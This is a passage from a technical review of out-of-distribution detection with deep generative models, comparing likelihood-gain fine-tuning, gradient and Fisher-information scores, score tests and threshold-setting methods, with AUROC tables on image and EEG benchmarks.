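Single-shot Fine-tune raises the average by about 0.25 over the likelihood threshold with all three models. With PixelCNN it almost matches the naive version, although it uses only one test image at a time. The ratio with a corrupted-data reference improves on the likelihood only for PixelCNN, so its success on a few well-known pairs did not generalize to the larger collection. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) likewise reports that methods trained with artificial outliers, made by perturbing the input data, fail for certain OOD datasets.

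The two-sided test, which needs no second model and no extra training, is the most informative comparison. It closes most of the gap between the likelihood threshold and Single-shot Fine-tune for the VAE and RealNVP. Much of the improvement can therefore be achieved by no longer treating a high likelihood as evidence that an input is in-distribution.

The benchmark is broad, but it includes only pairs of datasets that a classifier could separate with an AUROC of at least 0.999, so none are hard to tell apart in principle. This rule makes the ideal score's near-perfect average less surprising, because the ideal score, like the classifier, learns from both datasets. The rule probably excluded CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where likelihood regret did little better than chance. The benchmark also excludes inputs that an attacker has designed to fool the detector.

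High averages can also hide failures. Single-shot Fine-tune with a VAE averages 0.958 over 92 pairs, which is a total of 3.9 below perfect scores, so it could do no better than chance on seven pairs and still reach that average.

### Why did tuning all the weights work?

These results conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues, who found that refitting a whole VAE to the test input ruined detection of SVHN. They argue that a model whose decoder can change will overfit any input, familiar or not. Single-shot Fine-tune also changes the decoder but still averages 0.958 with a VAE.

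Chen and colleagues' method differs from Xiao and colleagues' in augmentation, training steps and penalty, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

**Augmentation** is the explanation Chen and colleagues favour. The two-Gaussian example shows how it could work. Let p_θ be N(0, 1) in each of 3,072 dimensions, and let OOD inputs come from N(0, 0.1²). Now fine-tune a copy on one input x until the likelihood of its training data stops rising. The result depends on which parameters can change and on whether the training data include altered copies:

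| Parameters that can change | Training data | Average gain, ID | Average gain, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variance shared by all dimensions | x | 0.5 nats | 5,553 nats |
| A mean for each dimension | x | 1,536 nats | 15 nats |
| A mean and a variance for each dimension | x | unlimited | unlimited |
| A mean and a variance for each dimension | x shifted by every possible amount | 1 nat | 5,554 nats |

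If only a shared variance can change, the model can learn that x is unusually concentrated near zero but cannot memorize individual values. The gain then separates the two groups almost perfectly. If each dimension has its own adjustable mean, fine-tuning moves every mean to the corresponding value of x. The gain is then half the sum of the squared values, which ranks inputs in the same wrong order as the plain threshold. If the variances can also shrink, the model can fit any input arbitrarily well, and the gain becomes useless.

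In the last row, the training data are all the circular shifts of x, so each dimension receives every value in x equally often. The model can no longer learn which value belongs in which dimension, so it learns only the overall mean and variance. The gain works again as a detection score, even though every parameter was free to change.

The shifts and rotations in Single-shot Fine-tune are much less thorough than this, so a neural network could still learn much of the layout of one image from its altered copies. The example shows only that augmentation could resolve the conflict.

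The experiments offer some indirect support. Fine-tuning on a single augmented image gave a higher average AUROC than fine-tuning on blocks of many images for both PixelCNN (0.976 against 0.888) and RealNVP (0.943 against 0.904). Blocks did better for the VAE (0.976 against 0.958), the model on which the two papers disagree.

Chen and colleagues also replaced or supplemented the shifts and rotations with other augmentations, including blur, noise, cropping, flipping and contrast changes. The results changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The choice of augmentation therefore matters little, but without a comparison to no augmentation, these results don't show how much augmentation itself contributes, which may be very little.

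The number of steps seems a weaker explanation. A shorter run gives a model less chance to memorize its input, but Chen and colleagues found that the AUROC hardly changed beyond 64 steps. Xiao and colleagues used 100 steps when they refitted the encoder. If they used a similar number for the whole VAE, the difference in steps is too small to explain much. Step counts are only a rough guide, though, because the learning rate also determines how far the weights move.

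Results for random noise also suggest that the failed runs did not end in complete memorization. Noise starts with by far the lowest likelihood, so it would gain the most if the VAE memorized every image. But Xiao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.002 for noise after refitting the whole VAE trained on CIFAR-10, which means that noise gained less than almost any photograph. The plain threshold, by contrast, detects noise perfectly. A short run probably cannot fit the VAE to thousands of unrelated pixel values, but it can quickly improve the VAE's prediction of a smooth image.

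The penalty could have corrected these errors because it raises the scores of both house numbers and noise. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, house numbers had a much higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, and noise had a much lower one. Their score had no such penalty, so their ablation tested only the gain.

The penalty's contribution depends on the units the algorithm used to compute it. In nats per image, the penalty would have been negligible, and augmentation would have to explain nearly all of the result. In nats per dimension, it would have dominated the score but probably still would not account for the full result. The two-sided test, which resembles the penalty, averages 0.897 with a VAE, compared with 0.958 for Single-shot Fine-tune, and the difference is larger with PixelCNN (0.843 against 0.976). The likelihood gain therefore seems to add information, at least for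 PixelCNN.

One experiment could test whether augmentation or the penalty is the explanation. It would start with a single VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tune all its weights on each test image, once using the image alone and once using augmented copies. After different numbers of steps, it would measure the AUROC for the gain alone, the penalty alone and their sum. If augmentation is the explanation, the gain alone should detect SVHN only with augmentation; if the penalty is, the gain alone should fail in both cases. The test sets should include noise, because that is where the failed version differs most from the plain threshold.

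Until someone runs this comparison, it would be unwise to drop either the augmentation or the penalty. With a VAE, refitting only the encoder also takes much less compute than fine-tuning the whole model, and it is clearer what it measures.

### When an update also helps the wrong inputs

A likelihood gain is useful only if unfamiliar inputs gain more than familiar ones. An update can succeed at its training objective and still have the wrong effect on the ranking of inputs, as Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found for time series in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*.

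They studied detectors that monitor measurements from sources such as water-treatment plants, servers and spacecraft. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, processes 12 time points at a time, and a large reconstruction error indicates an anomaly. Normal behaviour can drift after deployment, so the detector continues training on incoming data, a method called *test-time adaptation*. This risks teaching the detector to reconstruct anomalies too.

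Mao and colleagues removed the most direct form of this risk by using the benchmark labels to update only on normal points. They compared the updated detector with a frozen one in 180 settings (nine benchmarks, four optimizer configurations and five random seeds). Updating reduced the reconstruction error on the points used for updating in every setting, but detection got worse in 75 settings and clearly improved in only 90.

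Results, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, differed greatly between benchmarks. This area reflects what share of flagged points are real anomalies as the detector catches more of them. On PUMP, a water-treatment dataset, it rose by 33 percentage points on average. The updates sharply lowered the scores of normal points that had looked suspicious, while the least conspicuous anomalies largely kept their scores. On Daphnet, which contains wearable-sensor recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the area fell by 9 points. There the updates also lowered the scores of anomalies, even though no anomaly had contributed to the training loss.

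When the detector selected its own training points by their low anomaly scores, it clearly improved in only 27 of the 180 settings. This setup is closer to online Naive Fine-tune, which also learns from an unlabelled stream.

The time-series detector scores each window before updating on it, so anomalies become harder to find if earlier updates have lowered their errors. Single-shot Fine-tune uses the improvement from the update as the score, so it works only if unfamiliar inputs improve more than familiar ones. With either method, a falling training loss does not show how the two groups differ. Tests of a fine-tuning detector should therefore measure the gains on held-out ID inputs as well as on OOD inputs.

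The time-series results are only indirect evidence about likelihood gains. Mao and colleagues limit their conclusions to reconstruction-based detectors that update online, and warn that density models may behave differently. Their 180 settings also come from only nine benchmarks, so the share of failures could be quite different on other data.

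## Gradient scores that estimate the gain without fine-tuning

Single-shot fine-tuning takes 64 training steps per image. The gradient for the first step alone gives an estimate of how much the likelihood would rise. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the trained model and doesn't change any weights.

### From a gradient to a gain

Let g be the gradient of log p_θ(x) with respect to the model's parameters θ. It has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the log-likelihood of x rises as that parameter increases. A training step of size η changes the parameters by ηg, so to first order

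log p_{θ+ηg}(x) − log p_θ(x) ≈ η‖g‖²

For a very small step, the likelihood gain is therefore proportional to the squared length of the gradient. For longer steps the gradient itself changes along the way, and a quadratic approximation allows for this. If the parameters change by Δ, then

G(x) ≈ gᵀΔ − ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here F is the *Fisher information matrix*, the average of ggᵀ over inputs drawn from the model. It also equals the average curvature of −log p_θ. The right side is largest at Δ = F⁻¹g, where the estimated gain is ½ gᵀF⁻¹g.

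Unlike ‖g‖², this estimate does not depend on the units of the parameters. Neither quantity depends on the coordinates of the input, because a change of coordinates adds a term to log p_θ(x) that doesn't involve θ. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. The log-density itself does depend on the input's coordinates. They also report that converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value coordinates changed their log-densities by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. For comparison, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN that makes the plain likelihood threshold fail is about 1.1 bits per dimension.

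To see the estimate at work, take the two-Gaussian example again, with p_θ = N(0, 1) in each of 3,072 dimensions and OOD inputs from N(0, 0.1²). Let the only parameter be a variance shared by all dimensions, and let S be the sum of the squared values of x. Then g = (S − 3,072)/2 and F = 3,072/2, so the estimated gain is

½ g²/F = (S − 3,072)² / (4 × 3,072)

This estimate averages 0.5 nats for ID inputs and about 753 nats for OOD inputs, whose true gain is 5,553 nats. The OOD estimate is far too low because F describes the curvature for typical inputs, but it still ranks the two groups correctly. With this one parameter, the estimate ranks inputs exactly as the typicality test does.

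Adding parameters can make the score wrongly rank ID inputs above OOD inputs. If each dimension also has an adjustable mean, the means add S/2 to the estimate, which is far larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. The totals are then about 1,537 nats for ID inputs and 768 for OOD inputs. For an exact model, every parameter adds half a nat on average for ID inputs, so millions of uninformative parameters can outweigh a few informative ones.

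Scoring groups of parameters separately avoids this. An OOD input's score is more than 1,000 standard deviations above the ID average when only the variance is scored, and about 39 standard deviations below it when only the means are.

### Approximating the Fisher matrix

Dauncey and colleagues' Glow model has about 44 million parameters, so F has 44 million rows and columns. Storing F would take about 7,700 terabytes, and the score also requires its inverse.

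They computed small pieces of F for individual layers and found that the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the off-diagonal entries on average. They therefore approximate F within each layer as a constant times the identity matrix. The layer's contribution is then proportional to ‖g_j‖², where g_j is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer j. This approximation is crude because each row in a large layer has thousands of off-diagonal entries, whose combined effect may not be small.

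The norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so their plain sum would reflect only a few layers. Dauncey and colleagues instead compute log ‖g_j‖² on held-out ID images and fit a normal distribution to it for each layer, with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. Apart from a constant, the score of a new image is

Σ_j (log ‖g_j‖² − μ_j)² / (2σ_j²)

An unusually small gradient raises this score as much as an unusually large one, so the score now measures how far an image's gradients differ in size from those of familiar images and no longer estimates the gain. The sum also treats layers as independent. The measured gradient norms of neighbouring layers were strongly correlated, but the correlation weakened quickly with distance between layers.

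*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* keeps more of F in its score, ROSE. The derivation starts from a ratio statistic that needs only one trained model. The statistic compares how well the model fits the N training inputs plus x before and after a hypothetical refit to that enlarged dataset. To second order, the logarithm of this ratio is again proportional to gᵀF⁻¹g. Because the refit includes the training data, the parameters move only about 1/N as far as they would if the model were refitted to x alone, which makes the quadratic approximation more trustworthy.

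Within each layer, ROSE approximates F by a product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, F has a trillion entries, while each smaller matrix has a million. ROSE then standardizes each layer's score using ID data and takes the largest, so only unusually large gradients produce a high score.

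### Results on flows, diffusion models and VAEs

Dauncey and colleagues tested every ordered pair of five image sets. Two of these are new here: GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs, and ImageNet32, which is ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Besides Glow, they used a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. Computing its full likelihood bound and gradient took about a minute per image, so they used only the term for the last denoising step. For single images, the AUROCs included:

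| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Glow, typicality | Glow, layer gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, layer gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.341 | 0.566 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.284 | 0.357 |
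| Average of 20 pairs | | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.726 |

With Glow, the gradient score outperformed typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs. With the diffusion model it did so on only 10, and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it was barely better than chance. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow did better because its 1,353 layers provide more features than the diffusion model's 276. They also question whether a model of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32 should reject other photographs at all, since no clear semantic boundary separates these sets. This argument is reasonable for the photograph pairs, but it doesn't apply to the house numbers in SVHN.

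On a VAE that generated poor images, the gradient score's AUROCs for single images were all between 0.43 and 0.67. ROSE did much better on a different VAE. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, its AUROC was 0.907 on SVHN and 0.778 on CelebA, compared with 0.953 and 0.682 for likelihood regret on the same VAE. On LSUN scenes, ROSE's AUROC was only 0.526. On a mixture of all the OOD sets, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.918 and 0.913, but ROSE processed about 110 images per second and likelihood regret processed about 2.5. This is good evidence that, on a VAE, one gradient can replace a refit.

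ROSE also remained effective when the researchers changed the brightness of the CelebA faces, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.976. The ratio with a corrupted-data reference had AUROCs ranging from 0.010 on the darkest faces to 0.870 on the brightest. However, ROSE's AUROC was only 0.562 with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST.

### Combining a score test with typicality

Statisticians have used gᵀF⁻¹g since 1948, when C. R. Rao introduced it as the *score test* for whether a set of parameters fits new data. The related *likelihood-ratio test* uses twice the largest possible likelihood gain, which requires refitting the model. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, also tried two classical tests that depend on the refitted parameter values. Estimating those values with a few gradient steps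 proved very unstable, so they chose the score test. They approximated F by its diagonal, using the average squared gradient for each parameter over the training data.

The score test is paired with typicality because each can catch inputs that the other misses. Suppose the model is N(0, 1) in every dimension and only its means are adjustable. An input of all zeros has a gradient of zero, so the score test accepts it, but typicality flags it because its likelihood is far higher than a typical sample's.

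Suppose two inputs are drawn from the same Gaussian and all their minus signs are removed. Their likelihoods are ordinary, so the typicality test accepts them. But their gradients point in similar directions and add up. In 3,072 dimensions, the score statistic for the pair averages about 10,055, compared with 6,144 for two in-distribution inputs. A single such input would still pass both tests.

To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues convert each result to a *p-value*, the share of held-out ID inputs whose value is at least as extreme. They then use Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. For p-values of 0.04 and 0.10, this gives 11.0, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.026 if the tests are independent. In the case they checked, the correlation between the two statistics on ID images was −0.014.

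The AUROCs for single images show that the combination helps in some cases:

| Trained on / unfamiliar | Model | Gradient norm | Typicality | Score test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.871 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | Glow | 0.890 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.801 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Glow | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
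| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ | 0.267 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.991 |

When one test is close to chance, as typicality is in the second row, combining the two can give a worse result than using the other test alone. The unweighted gradient norm is the best score in the third row and the worst in the last, where it ranks the images in the wrong order. Weighting by F prevents that failure but lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation is worse for the larger models they used on colour images.

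### Partly trained models

Dauncey and colleagues base their score on the intuition that, once a model has converged, its likelihood for training images should be flat around the final parameters. Gradients should therefore be small for training images but still large for unfamiliar ones. If this were the main reason the score works, more training should improve detection.

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, found that it often doesn't. They trained Glow for 250 passes through the data, or *epochs*, and applied the same layer-gradient score to earlier versions of the model. For single images, their AUROCs included:

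| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Epoch of partly trained model | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 10 | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 50 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 100 | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 100 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 40 | 0.895 | 0.999 |

For the simple SVHN set, longer training made the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more, which contradicts the intuition about vanishing gradients. For ImageNet32, longer training moved the scores further apart, which is consistent with that intuition.

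The intuition is also wrong in theory. At the maximum of the likelihood, the gradients of the training images average to zero, but the individual gradients need not be small, because they can point in different directions and cancel. If the model is exact, the average of gᵀF⁻¹g over ID inputs equals the number of parameters, however long training lasts. Detection only requires the gradients of ID and OOD inputs to differ, which can happen early in training. Montazeran and Köthe suggest that the score responds mainly to colours and textures, which a model learns first.

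They also cite the argument that a badly fitted model can detect out-of-distribution inputs better than a perfect one. But that argument concerns likelihoods, not gradient norms, and nothing in early training pushes a model towards the particular misfit the argument requires.

The advantage of stopping early may be smaller than it looks. The epoch used in the comparison ranges from 10 to 150 across datasets, and if the researchers picked it for its AUROC on OOD images, the comparison favours the partly trained models. Someone without OOD data would not know when to stop. Bergamin and colleagues compared two versions of a Glow with the same test likelihood, and the score test's AUROC on SVHN was 0.794 for one and 0.689 for the other. Differences of a few hundredths between epochs may therefore be ordinary variation.

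The discrepancy between the two papers is larger. For a Glow fully trained on ImageNet32, with CelebA as the OOD set, Montazeran and Köthe report an AUROC of 1.000, while Dauncey and colleagues report 0.300 for essentially the same score. Image preparation is one possible cause. When Bergamin and colleagues changed only how they shrank the CelebA faces, the AUROC of a likelihood threshold with a CIFAR-10 Glow went from 0.534 to 0.756.

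### A counterpart for classifiers

A classifier models labels instead of inputs, so it has no likelihood of x to raise. One can ask instead how easily it could learn to give x any label at all. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turn this into a score:

1. Add x to the training set with the first possible label and refit the classifier.
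2. Record the probability that the refitted classifier gives to that label for x.
3. Repeat for every other label, starting from the original training set each time.
4. Add up the recorded probabilities and take the logarithm.

The sum is called the *normalizer* because dividing the recorded probabilities by it makes them add up to one. The score is its logarithm, the *predictive normalized maximum likelihood regret*. This is the worst-case extra loss of the best possible prediction, compared with a learner that knows the true label in advance. If the training data largely determine the label of x, refitting changes little, so the sum stays near 1 and the score near 0. If the classifier can be refitted to fit any label well, both are larger.

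Refitting a deep network for every label would be very slow, so Bibas and colleagues refit only the last layer and derive a formula for the result. If the original classifier gives label i the probability p_i, the refitted one gives it

p_i / (p_i + p_i^s (1 − p_i))

The score s lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly x would influence the fit. It is high when the features of x point in a direction where the training features vary little. Its formula uses the inverse of a matrix of training features, much as the score test uses F⁻¹.

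With two labels and s = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 both rise to 0.586. Their sum is 1.17, so the regret is 0.16 nats. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.990 and 0.092, so the regret is 0.08 nats. As the classifier's confidence approaches 100%, the regret approaches zero for any s below 1. An unfamiliar image that the classifier labels with extreme confidence can therefore go undetected, as it can with a plain confidence score.

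The regret detected OOD inputs much better than plain confidence did. For a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.899 to 0.984. For one trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 0.306 to 1.000. The method needs a labelled training set. The CIFAR-10 results also do not include CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, and most of the generative scores did poorly on that pair.

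### Gradients with respect to the input

Some detectors use the gradient of log p_θ(x) with respect to x. This measures how steeply the log-density changes with the pixels, not what fine-tuning would gain. It also depends on the coordinates used for the input. In the two-Gaussian example, the input gradient is −x, which is about ten times as long for ID inputs as for OOD inputs, so flagging large gradients would rank the two groups in the wrong order. *SCOPED* (2025) avoids this problem in diffusion models by comparing the squared gradient with the curvature of the log-density. Their ratio is about 1 for ID inputs in this example and 0.01 for OOD inputs.

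Large input gradients can still be a useful sign of unfamiliar images. In *Energy Generative Modeling*, Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026) tested an energy-based model, which assigns each image an energy equal to its negative log-likelihood plus a constant. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as OOD, the energy had an AUROC of 0.303, while the length of its input gradient had an AUROC of 0.885. With photographs of textures as OOD, the AUROCs were 0.533 and 0.641.

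Papers use the name "GradNorm" for different scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses it for a classifier score based on gradients with respect to the last layer's weights, which are larger for familiar inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses it for a gradient with respect to the input, and unfamiliar inputs have the larger gradients.

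## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

A score only ranks inputs, so to act on it an operator needs a cutoff above which the system flags an input. The operator usually has to choose this cutoff without knowing what the OOD inputs will look like.

### Setting the cutoff

An operator can control false alarms using only in-distribution (ID) data. The operator sets some ID inputs aside before training, scores them with the finished detector, and puts the cutoff at a high quantile of those scores. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the 95th percentile as a common choice, and it wrongly flags about 5% of later ID inputs. The cutoff does not determine the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, because that also depends on what those inputs are.

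The held-out inputs must be new to the model. A model tends to give its training data higher likelihoods than other data from the same source, so a cutoff based on training data would be too low and cause extra false alarms. Held-out inputs can also be too closely related to the training data. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested detectors on two-second segments of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and kept all of a person's segments on the same side of each split. Otherwise, the held-out segments would have resembled the training data more than a new patient's segments do.

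Suppose the cutoff is the k-th highest of n held-out scores. A new ID input is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the cutoff with probability k/(n + 1). For k = 50 and n = 1,000, this is 5.0%. The actual rate varies from one held-out sample to another, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With k = 5 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 2.1 points. Larger samples take longer to score, which matters for slow methods such as single-shot fine-tuning. At about 7 seconds per input, scoring 1,000 held-out inputs takes almost two hours.

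A detector that combines several tests needs a cutoff for the combination. If two independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of ID inputs, flagging every input that fails either test wrongly flags 9.75%. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) sets the cutoff by splitting the held-out data. It uses one half to convert each test result into a quantile and the other half to set a cutoff for the larger of the two quantiles. This works even when the tests are not independent, whereas a standard correction that assumes independence then gives far fewer false alarms than intended.

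On CIFAR-10, the actual false-alarm rate closely followed the target, but the proven guarantee is much looser. With 5,000 held-out images, a target of 5% and 95% confidence, it only ensures that the rate is below 19.6%. Any such guarantee lapses if the familiar inputs change after deployment, so the operator should keep checking the rate on recent inputs known to be familiar.

### When most flags are false

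Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 16% of the 590 flagged inputs are OOD.

This detector could have an AUROC of 0.99, which is the value if the scores of both groups follow Gaussians with the same variance. The AUROC compares one random OOD input with one random ID input, so it ignores how rare OOD inputs are. Raising the cutoff of the same detector leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the flags more reliable:

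| False alarm rate | OOD inputs flagged, of 100 | ID inputs flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 10 | 85% |

Two detectors with the same AUROC can also behave differently at a useful cutoff. Suppose detector A scores 90% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the rest below every ID input. Detector B scores every OOD input above 90% of ID inputs and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the operator tolerates false alarms on 5% of ID inputs, A catches 90% of OOD inputs and B catches none. A test report should therefore give the detection rate at the intended cutoff, along with the share of flagged inputs that are OOD when the test data contains a realistic proportion of them.

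In the EEG study, Bomatter and Gouk aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% and got 1.5%. The detector, SITN, caught about 99.5% of segments recorded at the wrong sampling rate. Half of all segments in that test had this fault. If only 1% had it, about 40% of flags would be correct. A wrong sampling rate would probably affect a whole recording, so an operator could wait for several flags from one recording before reacting.

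### Many kinds of unfamiliar input

A good result on one OOD set is only weak evidence that a detector will work on another. For the EEG model, the plain likelihood threshold had an AUROC of 0.950 on recordings with every channel measured relative to a single electrode, but 0.016 on recordings with activity above 15 Hz filtered out. The filtered signal is simpler, so this failure resembles the one on house numbers.

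Bomatter and colleagues ran a similar test with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and changes of contrast. Using likelihood as the score, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 detected several kinds of noise perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.19 for altered contrast. Its average AUROC, 0.59, was far from both results. Evaluations should report the worst case alongside the average because an operator cannot choose which kind of unfamiliar input arrives.

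Each pair of datasets should be tested in both directions. Training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN shows whether a score corrects the reversal, and swapping the two shows whether it worsens detection where the likelihood already works.

Differences in image preparation can make a test far too easy. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a diffusion-based detector separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images. When they shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC was 0.502. Enlarging had blurred one set, and the detector had picked up the blur. An AUROC close to 1 between two sets of photographs is a reason to check for differences in preparation.

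The data for choosing settings must be separate from the test data, and ideally contain different kinds of unfamiliar input. In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose settings for their diffusion-based detector on a validation set and report an average AUROC of 0.869 over 12 dataset pairs. With the same settings for every pair, the average was 0.834. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, the AUROC was 0.700 in the main results and 0.448 with the fixed settings, so the method of choosing settings can determine whether the detector appears to work at all.

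In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) used only ID data for these choices. They picked the network layer whose response best separated ID images from rotated and flipped copies. This avoids using information from the test sets, but it assumes that a layer sensitive to rotation is also sensitive to unfamiliar content. Tuning the corrupted-data reference on simulated shifts had left it worse than chance on one real dataset.

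A confidence interval usually covers less uncertainty than it seems to. Bomatter and colleagues resampled their test images and got an interval from 0.943 to 0.949 for one AUROC. This interval leaves out the effect of retraining the model, which could be much larger. Two Glow models with the same test likelihood had AUROCs about 0.1 apart under the same score test.

Finally, a detector should improve the system it protects. Bomatter and Gouk measured this with a classifier that labels EEG segments as normal or abnormal. The test data contained familiar segments and an equal number with the wrong sampling rate:

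| Segments the system rejects | Accuracy, familiar only | Accuracy, mixed data | Share of mixed data accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Those SITN flags | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Those with low classifier confidence | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

Low confidence identified hard cases among the familiar segments but did little to catch the faulty ones. The generative detector did the reverse, so the two methods complement each other.

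### Does the added term improve on the likelihood?

The likelihood threshold uses the score −log p_θ(x), and most of the remedies add a term to it:

S(x) = −log p_θ(x) + t(x)

The term t(x) is log p_ref(x) for the ratio score, log p_γ(x) for the likelihood gain, and minus the compressed length for the compression score. Likelihood regret has the same form, but the ELBO before refitting replaces log p_θ(x), and t(x) is the ELBO after refitting.

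Li, Wang and colleagues measure a score by the gap between its averages on OOD and ID inputs. They call a score *incrementally effective* if this gap is at least as large as the one for the likelihood. Subtracting the two gaps leaves only the added term:

A = E_out[t(x)] − E_in[t(x)]

A ratio score therefore widens the gap between ID and OOD inputs only if the reference model gives OOD inputs the higher average log-likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as OOD, a general reference model usually does this, because house numbers are easy to predict. If the roles are reversed, the same model gives the higher likelihood to the house numbers, which are now ID. The ratio then narrows the gap, even though the likelihood alone already ranks the two sets correctly.

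For a fixed reference, swapping the datasets changes only the sign of A. In the FLIF figures given earlier, an average SVHN image takes 3,871 fewer bits than an average CIFAR-10 image. Subtracting the compressed length therefore widens the gap by 3,871 bits when CIFAR-10 is the ID set and narrows it by the same amount when SVHN is. This exact symmetry doesn't hold for a reference retrained on each ID set, but its A is not guaranteed to be positive either.

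Two papers tested the PNG version of the compression score in both directions, Li, Wang and colleagues with a VAE and Bomatter and colleagues with a flow. These are the AUROCs before and after the correction:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | VAE likelihood | VAE, corrected | Flow likelihood | Flow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.757 | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
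| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.615 |

The correction helps when SVHN is the OOD set and hurts when SVHN is the ID set, as the analysis predicts. The drop in performance ranges from almost nothing with the VAE to 0.25 with the flow.

With CelebA as the ID set, the correction greatly improved detection with the VAE but made it much worse with the flow. An image's compressed length does not depend on the model, so the two groups probably cropped or shrank the faces differently.

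As the results for regret showed, a wider gap does not guarantee a better ranking. Doubling −log p_θ(x), for example, doubles its gap without changing the rank of any input. For CelebA and SVHN, the PNG correction lowered the flow's AUROC in both directions, from 0.179 to 0.077 in one and from 0.999 to 0.884 in the other. Because A cannot be negative in both directions, the AUROC fell in at least one of them even though the gap did not narrow.

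Conversely, the general-image reference helped a model trained on SVHN to detect CIFAR-10 even though A is negative for this pair. A is negative because photographs are harder for general models to predict than house numbers.

Li, Wang and colleagues designed their own score, Resultant, to keep A from becoming negative. It makes two changes to the ELBO of a VAE. The first replaces the fixed prior over codes with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images, so that codes unlike those become more suspicious. The second corrects for complexity in both directions. Let n be the number of components needed to reconstruct an image to a set accuracy, and n₀ a typical value for ID images. The correction uses

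C(x) = 1 − |n − n₀| / n₀

and a low C raises the OOD score. Unlike the PNG correction, this also penalizes images that are unusually complex.

The complexity part of the improvement requires C to be at least as high on average for ID images as for OOD images, so the improvement is not guaranteed, although they present it that way. Suppose n₀ is 20, and half of the ID images need 10 components and half need 30. The average C for ID images is then 0.5. If every OOD image needs 20 components, each has a C of 1, and the correction favours the OOD images.

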